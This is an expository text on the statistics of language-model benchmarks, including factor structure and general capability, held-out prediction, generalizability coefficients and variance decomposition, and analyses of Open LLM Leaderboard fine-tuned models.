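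An overall ranking can still be useful when the share is small. Krsteski and colleagues gave each model a single ability score, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's capability index across 74 models.

The choice of analysis matters even with the same source of data. Zhu extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. That share rose to 90.2% when he kept only one configuration of each base model, and to 94.5% when he used rank correlations. It fell to 59.6% when he removed the part of each score that release date predicts, although the 95% interval for that fall, −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points, includes zero.

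The number of factors also depends on the rule for keeping them. Under Kaiser's rule, analysts keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1. The average eigenvalue of a correlation matrix is 1, so even a table of random scores will have at least one component with an eigenvalue above 1. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills*, which covered 60 models and 44 benchmarks, used this rule together with a threshold for total variance to arrive at eight factors.

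### Components beyond the first

All the loadings Epoch AI lists for its first component are positive, which is consistent with a general capability. The second component has positive loadings on tests of office work and computer use, and negative loadings on video understanding, visual physics puzzles and the hardest tier of a maths benchmark. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The component is only borderline significant in parallel analysis. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses the same collection, likewise found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one with images.

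A minor axis of variation among released models could be the main one among fine-tuned models, which differ less in general capability. If the standard deviation on the general axis falls from 10 points to 1, as in the earlier correlation example, a trade-off with a standard deviation of 2 points moves from the second component to the first. Researchers who assume the first component is always general capability would then rank their conditions by the trade-off instead.

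A component can pass a significance test and still be unstable. Sha and Zhao analysed the results of 153 models on the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and found eight components that exceeded the level expected after random shuffling. The researchers then split the models into random halves 50 times and checked whether the same components appeared in both. The first component replicated clearly, with an average correlation of 0.86 between halves, and the second marginally, at 0.69. All the later ones were below 0.5. When several components have similar variances, a small change in which models are included can mix them together, so their individual loadings are not a reliable basis for naming separate skills. Because the analysis covered tasks within one benchmark, it does not show how many components would replicate across different benchmarks.

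### A general factor without a single cause

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that many overlapping abilities could produce a general factor with no general ability behind it. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities of equal importance, and each benchmark draws on a random 50 of them. Two benchmarks then share 25 abilities on average, which gives a correlation of 25/50, or 0.5. A one-factor model with every loading at 0.71 fits these correlations well, even though no single ability affects every benchmark.

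Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, is another explanation for the positive correlations between abilities. It holds that abilities begin separately but help one another to grow, as a child who reads better can learn more from a maths textbook, so the correlations develop over time without a common cause. Krakauer therefore distinguishes *psychometric g*, the statistical regularity, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes it, and notes that a large first component establishes only psychometric *g*.

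There is also a commercial explanation for why language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability determines performance on very different tasks, with a "contingent" world, in which developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI treats the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths without further investment.

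The usual reply is that benchmark scores can predict one another without a single common cause. In Thomson's example, the average of four benchmarks correlates at 0.63 with a fifth that draws on another 50 abilities chosen at random. A developer who only wants to know which released model is likely to do well on a new test can use that average without deciding which theory is right.

The reply is less convincing for fine-tuning, because the prediction relies on abilities continuing to vary together. Training on a narrow set of maths problems might improve five of the 100 abilities and leave the rest unchanged. Maths scores would then rise, but the score on a benchmark that used none of the five would not change. If the correlations came from a single ability and the training improved it, both scores would rise. Researchers can't distinguish these cases in advance from the score table, so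 they have to test whether the axis predicts a benchmark that wasn't used to construct it.

### Predicting a benchmark left out of the fit

In the simplest version of this test, researchers remove one benchmark from the table, calculate the axis from the others, and compare how the conditions rank on that axis with how they rank on the removed benchmark. They repeat this for each benchmark. This is a stronger test than checking for a large first component, because an axis fits the scores used to calculate it better than new ones.

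If we leave coding out of the invented table, the first component of the other three benchmarks has loadings of 0.58 on maths, 0.58 on science and −0.58 on instruction following. It ranks the conditions A, B, C, D, which is also their order on coding. A random ranking would match that order 1 time in 24. If we leave out instruction following instead, the first component again ranks the conditions A, B, C, D, but their order on instruction following is the reverse. The first component of the full table accounted for all the variance in instruction following because PCA fitted a negative loading to those scores. Without the scores, we would naturally assume that a better model will also do better on the held-out benchmark, which is wrong here.

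Another version of the test uses some models' scores on the held-out benchmark. For A, B and C, the instruction-following and maths scores always add up to 120. D scored 46 on maths, so we predict 74 on instruction following, which is correct. This version detects any stable relation between benchmarks, including a trade-off. Only the version that uses no scores from the held-out benchmark tests whether a lead carries over to a benchmark that nobody has run yet.

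Coding was easy to predict because science, which has the same pattern, remained in the table. A fairer test removes the whole group of similar benchmarks. As with correlations, the axis and the held-out benchmark's scores should come from different training runs. The result also needs a baseline, such as the plain average of the remaining benchmarks.

Zhu applied a structural test and a predictive test to 96 model configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks. Four were "economic" benchmarks, meant to represent paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. For the structural test, he adjusted for release date and checked whether these four formed their own factor. Parallel analysis kept only one factor for all 12 benchmarks, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

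For the predictive test, Zhu removed one economic benchmark at a time and estimated three factors from the other 11. He used four-fifths of the models to learn how the factors related to the missing benchmark, then predicted its scores for the remaining fifth. The three factors explained 81% of the variance in the missing scores, compared with 77% for a plain average of the 11 benchmarks. The difference in mean squared error was 0.037 on standardised scores, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. This result conflicts with the other test, which gave no evidence for a second factor.

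Part of the explanation is that parallel analysis becomes stricter when the first component is large. The eigenvalues of 12 benchmarks add up to 12, and the first was 9.53, which left 2.47 for the other 11. To pass, the second eigenvalue had to exceed 1.57, or 64% of the remainder, but it was 0.91. A real but modest second factor would fail this test and could still improve predictions slightly.

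The three factors predicted better than the single average with linear methods, which had the smallest errors, but worse with methods based on decision trees. They also improved predictions for seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks, so the additional structure was not limited to economic tasks. Because Zhu removed only one economic benchmark at a time, the other three could help to predict it.

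Kearns also compared his combined model with two alternatives, using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. In his model, a language model's size helps determine several capabilities, and these determine its benchmark scores, with an allowance for error. It fitted the data better, after a penalty for complexity, than ordinary factor analysis, which ignores size. It also predicted left-out benchmarks more accurately than a method that uses principal components as measures of capability and so does not separate out measurement error. Kearns argues that these components fit the observed benchmarks too closely to predict new ones well.

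Among released models, however, even a poor measure of capability can predict a new benchmark, because newer and larger models tend to do better on everything. In Zhu's data, release date and scale alone explained 46% of the variance in the missing economic scores. The same problem affects *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where a single capability score explained 85% of the variance in models' time horizons (the length of task a model can complete). Fine-tuned versions of one base model hardly differ in size or age, so researchers who want to know whether condition A's lead will carry over to new benchmarks need to hold out benchmarks within their own set of conditions.

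## Splitting the variance among conditions, benchmarks and runs

Holding out a benchmark tests one prediction at a time. Researchers can also use *generalizability theory* to estimate how much of the variance comes from each source, and so how much of the gap between two averages would remain with other benchmarks and new training runs. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues, 1972) describes the theory, which grew out of educational and psychological testing. The arithmetic is the same for fine-tuned models.

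### Condition effects and interaction in the invented table

Subtracting each benchmark's average from the scores in its column removes differences in difficulty between benchmarks. This leaves A and D four points from zero on every benchmark, and B and C two points from zero. The sum of squares is therefore 8 × 16 + 8 × 4 = 160.

The conditions' averages lie 2, 1, −1 and −2 points from the overall mean. These differences account for 4 × (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 40 of that total, which is what the whole sum of squares would be if each condition had the same advantage or disadvantage on all four benchmarks. The other 120 is the *interaction*, which arises because the size or direction of the differences between conditions varies from benchmark to benchmark.

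A mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of values that can vary independently. The four condition effects must add up to zero, so three of them determine the fourth, and conditions have 3 degrees of freedom. The interaction has (4 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 9 degrees of freedom.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
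| Condition | 40 | 3 | 13.3 | Vcb + 4 × Vc |
| Interaction | 120 | 9 | 13.3 | Vcb |

Vc is the variance of a shared condition effect, which moves every benchmark by the same amount. Vcb is the variance of the interaction. Vcb appears in both rows because benchmark-specific effects don't cancel fully when four benchmarks are averaged, so the averages would differ somewhat even if Vc were zero. Subtracting one row from the other gives Vc = (13.3 − 13.3) / 4 = 0. The averages in the invented table are exactly as far apart as we would expect from benchmark-specific effects alone.

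Without instruction following, the three remaining columns are identical once we remove difficulty, so the whole sum of squares of 120 comes from the conditions. The mean square is 120/3 = 40, Vc is 40/3 = 13.3, and the interaction is zero.

### Why one component fits a table with no shared effect

The first principal component accounted for 100% of the variance in the same table because its loading on instruction following was negative. In a variance decomposition, any departure from equal loadings counts as interaction:

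**condition effect = average loading × G(c)**

**interaction = (loading − average loading) × G(c)**

The loadings of +1, +1, +1 and −1 average 0.5. A's position on the general axis is +4, so its condition effect is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Its interaction is 0.5 × 4 = 2 on maths, science and coding, and −1.5 × 4 = −6 on instruction following.

The estimate of Vc is zero even though the average loading is 0.5. The loadings have a standard deviation of 1, so the average of four has a standard error of 1/√4, or 0.5. If these benchmarks are a random sample from a larger pool, the pool's average loading could easily be zero, and a condition high on the axis would then gain nothing on a typical new benchmark.

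Unequal loadings are less of a problem when they have the same sign. With loadings of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, A would lead D by 12 points on one benchmark and by 4 on another, but the order would be A, B, C, D on all four. The interaction would account for only 20 of the 180 units in the sum of squares, and dividing each column by its standard deviation would remove it. The same scaling would not remove the trade-off in the original table, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of a loading.

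### Adding repeated runs

Repeated runs make it possible to separate the interaction from noise, and to split the noise into luck that affects all of a run's scores and luck that affects only one. Runs are *nested* in conditions because each run belongs to one condition, and *crossed* with benchmarks because every run is scored on every benchmark. *Some Measurement Characteristics of Aggregated Versus Individual Scores* (Brennan, 1993) analyses the same structure in schools, where each pupil belongs to one group and all pupils answer the same items.

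There are now four variances to estimate. Vr is the variance of the luck that a run's scores share, and Vrb is the variance of the remaining noise in single scores. With *nb* benchmarks and *nr* runs of each condition, the expected mean squares are:

| Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Vrb + nr × Vcb + nb × Vr + nb × nr × Vc |
| Runs within conditions | Vrb + nb × Vr |
| Condition by benchmark | Vrb + nr × Vcb |
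| Run by benchmark, within conditions | Vrb |

The last row gives Vrb directly. Subtracting it from each of the two middle rows, then dividing by nb and nr respectively, gives Vr and Vcb. Vc is the mean square for conditions minus the two middle rows plus the last row, all divided by nb × nr. Adding the last row corrects for subtracting Vrb twice.

If there is only one run of each condition, the table has no rows for runs. The expected mean square for conditions is then Vcb + Vrb + nb × (Vc + Vr), so the usual estimate of Vc includes Vr as well. Chance differences between runs that shift scores on all benchmarks together therefore can't be distinguished from differences in general capability.

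Suppose conditions E and F are equally good. In the first pair of runs, E scores 52, 42 and 32 on maths, science and coding, and F scores 48, 38 and 28. E leads by four points on every benchmark, so the interaction is zero and the estimate of Vc is 8, which looks like a difference in general capability. When the researchers train both again, E gets the lower set of scores and F the higher. The two conditions now have identical averages over the two runs, and the variance of 8 is attributed to Vr instead.

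The formula gives Vc = −4 for the four runs together. A variance can't be negative, but the formula subtracts noisy numbers, so its estimate can fall below zero when the true variance is near zero. Analysts usually report such an estimate as zero.

### The generalizability coefficient

The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variance in the conditions' average scores that would persist if the researchers drew new benchmarks and trained new runs. Brennan's formula for groups, in the terms used for fine-tuning, is

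**G = Vc / (Vc + Vcb/nb + Vr/nr + Vrb/(nb × nr))**

This G describes the whole comparison, while G(c) is one condition's position on the general axis. In the invented table, G is 0 with all four benchmarks and 1 without the instruction-following benchmark.

Suppose that Vc = 1, Vcb = 4, Vr = 1 and Vrb = 1. Six benchmarks and three runs give

G = 1 / (1 + 4/6 + 1/3 + 1/18) = 0.49

A coefficient of 0.49 means the averages from two studies of this size, with different benchmarks and runs, would correlate at about 0.49. If all the effects are normally distributed, the two studies would put about 66% of pairs of conditions in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

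Increasing the runs from three to ten raises G to 0.56. With six benchmarks, G cannot exceed 0.60, because more runs do not reduce the 4/6 that benchmark-specific effects contribute to the error variance. Keeping three runs and increasing the benchmarks to 24 raises G to 0.66. With three runs, G cannot exceed 0.75, because the run-to-run variation shared across benchmarks contributes 1/3 regardless of the number of benchmarks.

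The Spearman–Brown formula would predict a reliability of 0.79 for 24 benchmarks. It assumes that a longer test reduces all error, but adding benchmarks doesn't reduce the random variation between training runs.

### Spending a budget

The best use of a budget depends on the variances and on what each part costs. Suppose that one training run costs as much as ten benchmark tests. With the variances above and at most 102 cost units for each condition, the choices include:

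| Runs | Benchmarks | Cost | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 102 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 41 | 102 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 24 | 102 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 15 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 7 | 102 | 0.57 |

Three or four runs with a broad set of benchmarks is best, and a single run with 92 benchmarks is worst. If we swap two of the variances, so that Vcb = 1 and Vr = 4, the advice reverses, and adding runs helps more than adding benchmarks. Six benchmarks and three runs then give 0.39. Increasing the runs to ten raises this to 0.63, while increasing the benchmarks to 24 raises it only to 0.42. A small pilot with at least two runs per condition can give a first indication of which variance is larger.

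Extra benchmarks help only to the extent that their specific effects are independent. If the 24 benchmarks were six groups of four near-copies, the benchmark-specific effects would average out no better than with six benchmarks. Adding items to a benchmark does not reduce the error from Vcb. It makes the score more precise, but a condition that has learned the benchmark's answer format will keep that advantage on every added item.

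Sometimes a variance decomposition shows that the available choices matter little. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school maths lessons and compared the ratings with measures of how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so better choices would leave most of the error.

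### When a language model does the scoring

Many benchmarks with open-ended answers use a language model as a judge. If judges disagree about which conditions are better, that is another interaction, and neither more items nor more training runs will remove it. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this interaction with about 350,000 judgments of up to 59 systems on four sets of questions. Most of the systems were combinations of a model and a prompt setup. Nine judges each scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

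With one judge and an unlimited number of items, the coefficient approaches

**Vs / (Vs + Vsj)**

Here Vs is the variance among systems and Vsj is the variance from systems ranking differently under different judges. The formula does not include the number of items, so it gives a ceiling that adding items cannot raise. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.60 across all nine judges and 0.80 across the six current ones. Anand included the other three judges (a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate) to study disagreement. On the other three question sets, the ceiling for a single current judge was between 0.83 and 0.93.

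Under MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, two judges with 30 items were as reliable as one judge with 77 items, both with a reliability coefficient of 0.75. One judge would not have reached 0.80 with any number of items, because the ceiling for one judge under those instructions was just below 0.80.

The ceiling almost disappeared, rising to 0.986, when the judges had to choose the better of two answers rather than give a mark. This estimate comes from only 11 systems and has an interval from 0.934 to 1. The change also introduced a bias toward the answer shown first, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often in that position. Evaluators can deal with this by presenting each pair in both orders.

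Repeated scoring is useful only if the judge scores the answer afresh each time. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies of earlier replies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### The trained model or the training recipe

With the original variances (1, 4, 1 and 1), six benchmarks and one run of each condition, the true coefficient is 0.35. Mistaking shared luck for capability gives 0.71 instead, though that figure correctly measures how reliably the study ranks these particular trained models on new benchmarks. It suits a developer who intends to release one of them, because the model's luck is now fixed in its weights and can count as part of its quality. A developer who intends to repeat the training on a larger base model needs the lower figure.

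Brennan gives an example of the same gap from student ratings of 15 physics classes. With 20 students per class and eight questions, the coefficient was 0.83 for individual students but 0.65 for classes, contrary to the common belief that group averages are always more reliable. According to *The Effect of Ignoring Classroom-Level Variance*, an analysis of school rankings that leaves out differences between classrooms overstates the reliability of a school's average if those classrooms are a sample from a larger population.

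When Anand treated each combination of model and prompt setup as a separate system, MT-Bench had a ceiling of 0.60 with all nine judges. The ceiling fell to 0.40 when Anand asked whether the benchmark could separate the underlying models.

### Benchmarks as a sample or as the whole target

The formula for G treats the benchmarks as a random sample from a larger stock. The alternative is to treat them as fixed, which means, as the Council of Europe's *Generalizability Theory* explains, that the interest is in these very items. Benchmark-specific effects then stop being error, because they are part of what the researchers want to measure:

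**G for fixed benchmarks = (Vc + Vcb/nb) / (Vc + Vcb/nb + Vr/nr + Vrb/(nb × nr))**

With six benchmarks and three runs, this raises the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.81. In the invented table, which has no noise, it rises from 0 to 1. A has the highest average on those four benchmarks and would have it again after retraining, but the table is no evidence that A would have the highest average on four others.

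Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, illustrates the same choice with a test of writing ability. With three essay topics and two examiners, the same data give a coefficient of 0.74 if the topics are treated as a sample and 0.88 if they are treated as fixed. The higher figure supports a narrower claim, because an investigator who treats the topics as fixed can't infer anything about how the writers would do on other topics.

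Researchers can treat benchmarks as fixed when the tests are themselves the requirement, such as a company's acceptance tests for a product. To make a claim about general capability, they have to treat the benchmarks as a sample from a larger set. That set is partly imaginary, because researchers choose benchmarks that are well known, cheap to run or relevant to their project, rather than drawing them at random. Brennan responds that the investigator has to define the set, and that readers can then judge whether it matches their own concerns. In the invented table, G is 1 if the larger set contains only technical tests like maths, science and coding, and 0 if it also contains tests of instruction following in about the same proportion as the table. Both figures are correct for their own set, so a coefficient means little unless the researchers say which set they mean.

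The runs should normally count as a sample, whether the researchers treat the benchmarks as fixed or as a sample. If both were fixed, no error would remain and the coefficient would be 1 by definition.

G also applies only to comparisons between conditions, where benchmark difficulty cancels out. Difficulty matters when a developer compares an average with a fixed pass mark. The difficulty terms in the invented table have a variance of about 288, so difficulty alone would give the average of four such benchmarks a standard deviation of 8.5 points. On four other benchmarks, A's average could easily have been 41 or 58 instead of 49.5, with no change in the model.

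### How uncertain the estimates are

The estimate of Vc is less precise when there are few conditions, as in most comparisons. With four conditions, it has three degrees of freedom. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a variance estimated with three degrees of freedom runs from 0.32 to 13.9 times the estimate. With 20 conditions, it runs from 0.58 to 2.1 times the estimate.

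This uncertainty carries over to G. If we treat the invented table as a random sample with normally distributed effects, its G of 0 has a 95% interval from 0 to 0.93. The scores show a clear trade-off, but four conditions and four benchmarks are too few to rule out a shared effect in the larger population.

The error part of the formula is easier to estimate than the variance among conditions because it has more degrees of freedom. Four conditions, six benchmarks and three runs give 15 for the interaction and eight for shared luck, but only three for the conditions. Even with 42 systems, Anand found that the interval for the variance among systems was wider than the estimate itself, while the smallest difference the benchmark could detect was known to within about 7%. In a small comparison, the standard error of the difference between two averages is therefore more dependable than G. This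 standard error is the square root of twice the error variance, or about 1.45 points with the variances above, six benchmarks and three runs.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how wide the interval for G can be in a large study. It scored 60,112 answers from six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three *scaffolds*, programs that manage how a model works on a question, for example by splitting the question among several copies of the model.

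Gringras used a generalizability analysis to estimate how reliably the average safety score ranks the models, treating both the benchmarks and the scaffolds as samples. The analysis covered five models because a sixth lacked usable sycophancy results. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interaction between models and benchmarks was the largest source of error, at about 59% of what the study calls the total random variance. A model that was safer than the others on one benchmark was often not safer on another.

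That percentage depends on what the total includes. When Gringras analysed individual answers rather than averages, the same interaction accounted for only 1.9% of the variance. Another 77.6% was among answers from the same model on the same benchmark with the same scaffold. Those differences largely average out over hundreds of questions, whereas the interaction remains.

The average effect of a scaffold could also hide opposite effects on different benchmarks. A scaffold that used several cooperating agents lowered safety scores by 0.8 percentage points overall, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. But it lowered the score on the bias benchmark by 7.6 points and raised the score on the truthfulness benchmark by 4.1.

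Gringras concludes that a single safety score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model. The interval supports caution but does not show that the ranking is unreliable, since a coefficient of 0.88 would be good by most standards. The estimate also changed considerably with the analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. All three intervals included zero.

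The interval is wide mainly because there were only five models. Gringras calculated it by repeatedly drawing five models at random from the five, with repeats allowed, and such a draw contains only 3.4 different models on average. Expanding to 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would reduce the error and raise the projected coefficient to 0.51, but finding out how much the models differ overall would still require more models.

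## What thousands of public fine-tuned models show

The Open LLM Leaderboard has thousands of models, compared with the five in Gringras's analysis, and many are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of models, tested them all with the same software. Hardy and colleagues analysed the 4,287 models submitted by 13 March 2025, which together gave almost 88 million answers.

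Four of the six benchmarks have come up already: BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and MATH. The leaderboard uses only the hardest level of MATH. The other two are GPQA, which has graduate-level questions written by experts, and IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows instructions that a program can check. The six benchmarks range from 531 items for IFEval to 11,864 for MMLU-Pro.

### Six structures for the same answers

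Hardy and colleagues compared six factor structures. Four were defined earlier: one factor, correlated factors, hierarchical and bifactor. The fifth gives each benchmark its own factor and assumes the factors are unrelated. The sixth is a bifactor model whose benchmark factors may correlate.

Fitting more than 20,000 items at once is impractical, so the researchers drew a small random set of items from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to it, and repeated this 400 times. They used the comparative fit index to measure how well each structure reproduced the correlations between items, and the AUC to measure how well it predicted answers left out of the fit. The AUC is the probability that the structure rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows medians across the item samples.

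| Structure | Comparative fit index | AUC on left-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Correlated factors | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.86 | 0.58 |

A structure with six unrelated factors predicts left-out answers well, because a fine-tuned model's other answers on the same benchmark are a good guide. But it implies that the benchmarks don't correlate, which is clearly wrong. The most flexible structure reproduces the correlations best but predicts badly, which suggests that it has fitted noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor model because it does well on both measures and is easy to interpret. Its fit index is still well below the usual standard of 0.95, though they argue that such standards come from much smaller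 datasets.

A flexible structure can also fit well for reasons unrelated to the benchmarks. To check this, the researchers shuffled the benchmark labels, so that an item from MATH might count as part of IFEval, and refitted the structures. The bifactor model's average fit index fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. A single general factor, which uses no labels, scored 0.76. So nearly half of the bifactor model's advantage over the single factor remained when its six groups were meaningless.

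The good fit is weak evidence that the six benchmarks measure six separate skills. Items from different benchmarks share features such as answer format, and pairs of items stayed correlated in ways that none of the six structures explained. Hardy and colleagues add that bifactor models of human test scores are known to exaggerate the general factor, and that nobody has studied whether the same is true for language models.

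### Where the variance comes from

The second analysis uses four labels to split the variance in the leaderboard's scores, where each model has one score per benchmark. *Architecture* is the base model's family and generation. *Contributor* is the account that submitted the model, combined with whether the model or its base has since disappeared from the site. *Deployment type* combines the model's numerical precision with its kind, such as a chat model or a merge (a model made by combining the weights of others). The fourth label is the benchmark.

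| Source | Share of variance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% | Some benchmarks are harder for every model |
| Contributor | 9% | Some accounts submit better models on all benchmarks |
| Architecture | 4% | Some base families are better on all benchmarks |
| Deployment type | 2% | Some types are better on all benchmarks |
| Combinations of these three labels | 13% | For example, a contributor who does well with one family only |
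| Benchmark by deployment type | 5% | A type gains on some benchmarks relative to others |
| Benchmark by contributor | 4% | The same, for contributors |
| Benchmark by architecture | 3% | The same, for families |
| Benchmark with two other labels | 3% | The same, for combinations of labels |
| Residual | 15% | Noise, and differences among models with the same labels |

The benchmark share is large but does not affect rankings. The contributor share covers differences between accounts that the other labels don't capture, including their data, computing power and training recipes. Hardy and colleagues warn against treating it as the causal effect of a person. The contributor share exceeded the architecture share under three ways of grouping the labels, although the 95% intervals overlap (3% to 13% for contributors and 2% to 10% for architecture).

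Deployment type is the closest of the four labels to a fine-tuning condition. It accounts for 2% of the variance as a shared effect and 5% as an interaction with the benchmark, whereas for contributors the shared effect is more than twice the interaction. We can put the unrounded shares into the formula for the generalizability coefficient, leaving out the residual and the other interactions:

**G for deployment type = 1.9 / (1.9 + 4.9/nb)**

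G for deployment type rises from 0.28 with one benchmark to 0.70 with all six, while G for contributors rises from 0.70 to 0.93. A single benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which type of tuning is better in general. Both shares for deployment type are imprecise, with intervals of 0% to 6% for the shared effect and 2% to 7% for the interaction.

Because the leaderboard has no repeated training runs, the residual combines noise with real differences between models from the same contributor, family and type.

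### Size and tuning labels as predictors of the factors

In the third analysis, Hardy and colleagues gave each model a position on the general factor and on six benchmark-specific factors. They then explained each position with a regression:

**position = constant + size effect × log₁₀(size) + label effects + contributor effect + remainder**

They estimated the positions and the regression together, which accounts for error in the positions. The coefficients below are on the scale of the factors, not in percentage points.

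| | General | IFEval | MuSR | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the size | +1.05 | −0.08 | +0.04 | +0.13 | +0.52 |
| Chat template or instruction tuning | −0.22 | +1.82 | −1.03 | +0.29 | +0.08 |
| Chat model | −1.05 | −0.84 | +0.52 | −0.92 | −0.31 |
| Pretrained only | −1.19 | −0.86 | +0.70 | −0.61 | −0.40 |

Model size mainly affects the general factor. It also affects the MMLU-Pro factor, which is consistent with larger models storing more facts. The other specific factors hardly depend on size. Hardy and colleagues describe a small negative relation between size and the MuSR factor, but the coefficient in their table is slightly positive and unreliable.

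The label for a chat template or instruction tuning has a very different pattern, with shifts of +1.82 on the IFEval-specific factor, −1.03 on the MuSR-specific factor and −0.22 on the general factor. If a one-unit rise in any of these factors adds one unit to the log-odds of getting an item right, the first shift alone would raise a 50% chance of success on an IFEval item to 86%. On a MuSR item with the same starting chance, the second shift alone would lower it to 26%, and the third alone would lower it to 45%.

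Each type's coefficient is relative to a baseline category, so comparing two kinds of model is more useful. A chat model with a template differs from a pretrained model without one by (−1.05 − 0.22) − (−1.19) = −0.08 on the general factor. The same calculation gives +1.84 on the IFEval factor, −1.21 on the MuSR factor and −0.02 on the MATH factor. Nearly all the difference between these two kinds of model is therefore benchmark-specific.

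A chat template is the fixed layout that separates a user's message from the model's reply. The template label reflects both the model's training and how the evaluation presented the questions, and the regression can't separate the two.

Hardy and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may impair the flexible reasoning that MuSR requires, but their evidence for the fall on MuSR is weaker than their evidence for the rise on IFEval. The reliability of each coefficient, based on how much it changes from one sample of items to another, is 0.99 for IFEval and 0.47 for MuSR. A model's position on the MuSR factor also had a median reliability of only 0.29 in the item samples, compared with 0.68 for IFEval and 0.85 for the general factor. The 0.99 indicates that the IFEval result would hold with different items, but every sample contained the same models, so a different set of models could still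 give a different coefficient.

### The top of the ranking

Ranking the models by the general factor gives an order that has a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stays there. About 20 would stay if both sets of scores were normally distributed, so the order changes much more at the very top than the overall correlation suggests. Of the models in the bottom 1%, 64% stay there.

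One likely reason is selection. Reaching the top of thousands of models takes more than general capability, and an unusually high IFEval or MATH score can make up the difference. Such a score counts for less in the general factor. The method may also contribute, because the regression pulls each model's estimated position towards what its size and labels predict. Some of the models that fell may be better than others of their size and type for reasons that the labels don't record.

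### The base model as a confounder

Hardy and colleagues adjusted for size and contributor in this regression, but not for the base model. Pooling models fine-tuned from different base models can make scores on two benchmarks correlate even if no kind of fine-tuning affects both. The base model is then a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables correlate without either affecting the other.

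Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) grouped the leaderboard's models by base model in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. The leaderboard has a column for the base model, but the model listed there is often itself fine-tuned. The researchers therefore inferred the original base from each model's name, architecture and size, and left it blank when the evidence was weak. This gave a base for 3,360 of 4,576 models.

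They ran a principal component analysis within each of the eight largest groups and compared the spaces spanned by the first three components. On a distance scale where 0 means identical, five bases were within 0.03 of one another: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The other three, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, were between 0.23 and 0.36 from those five. The benchmarks therefore relate to one another differently in some groups than in others, and an analysis of the whole leaderboard mixes these patterns.

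The choice of models to include also affects how accurately missing scores can be predicted. Jin and colleagues hid half of the scores on three benchmarks for versions of Qwen2.5-14B and estimated them from the remaining scores. Estimates based only on the 332 versions of that model had a lower average error than estimates based on the whole leaderboard for 19 of the 20 possible sets of three benchmarks. In one typical case, the error fell from 12.4 to 7.0 points.

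Among versions of a single base, the first component still accounted for between 63% and 91% of the variance. This is surprising, because versions of one base should differ less in general capability than models across the whole leaderboard. The analysis seems to have used raw scores, so IFEval, where fine-tuned versions differ most, would dominate the first component. Damaged models may also contribute. Some versions had a lower average score than their base, and when Jin and colleagues removed them, the spread of scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro narrowed considerably. A general axis among fine-tuned models can therefore partly measure how much training damaged them.

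Jin and colleagues also estimated the average effect of fine-tuning after adjusting for the computing power used to train the base model. The estimates were +13.9 points on IFEval, +3.7 on MATH, +1.6 on MuSR, −0.9 on BBH, −2.2 on GPQA and −4.4 on MMLU-Pro. They caution that these are causal effects only if people fine-tuned different base models for similar purposes. If developers chose Qwen models for maths because Qwen models respond well to maths training, the estimates would be biased.

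### Hierarchical Component Analysis

Jin and colleagues then tried to find out which capabilities influence which. Their method, Hierarchical Component Analysis (HCA), uses the differences between base models as evidence. In a single group of models, a correlation between instruction following and maths could reflect an effect in either direction. HCA assumes that capabilities affect benchmarks the same way for every base model, but that the strength of the links between capabilities can vary. Under this assumption, only some causal orders of the capabilities fit all the base models.

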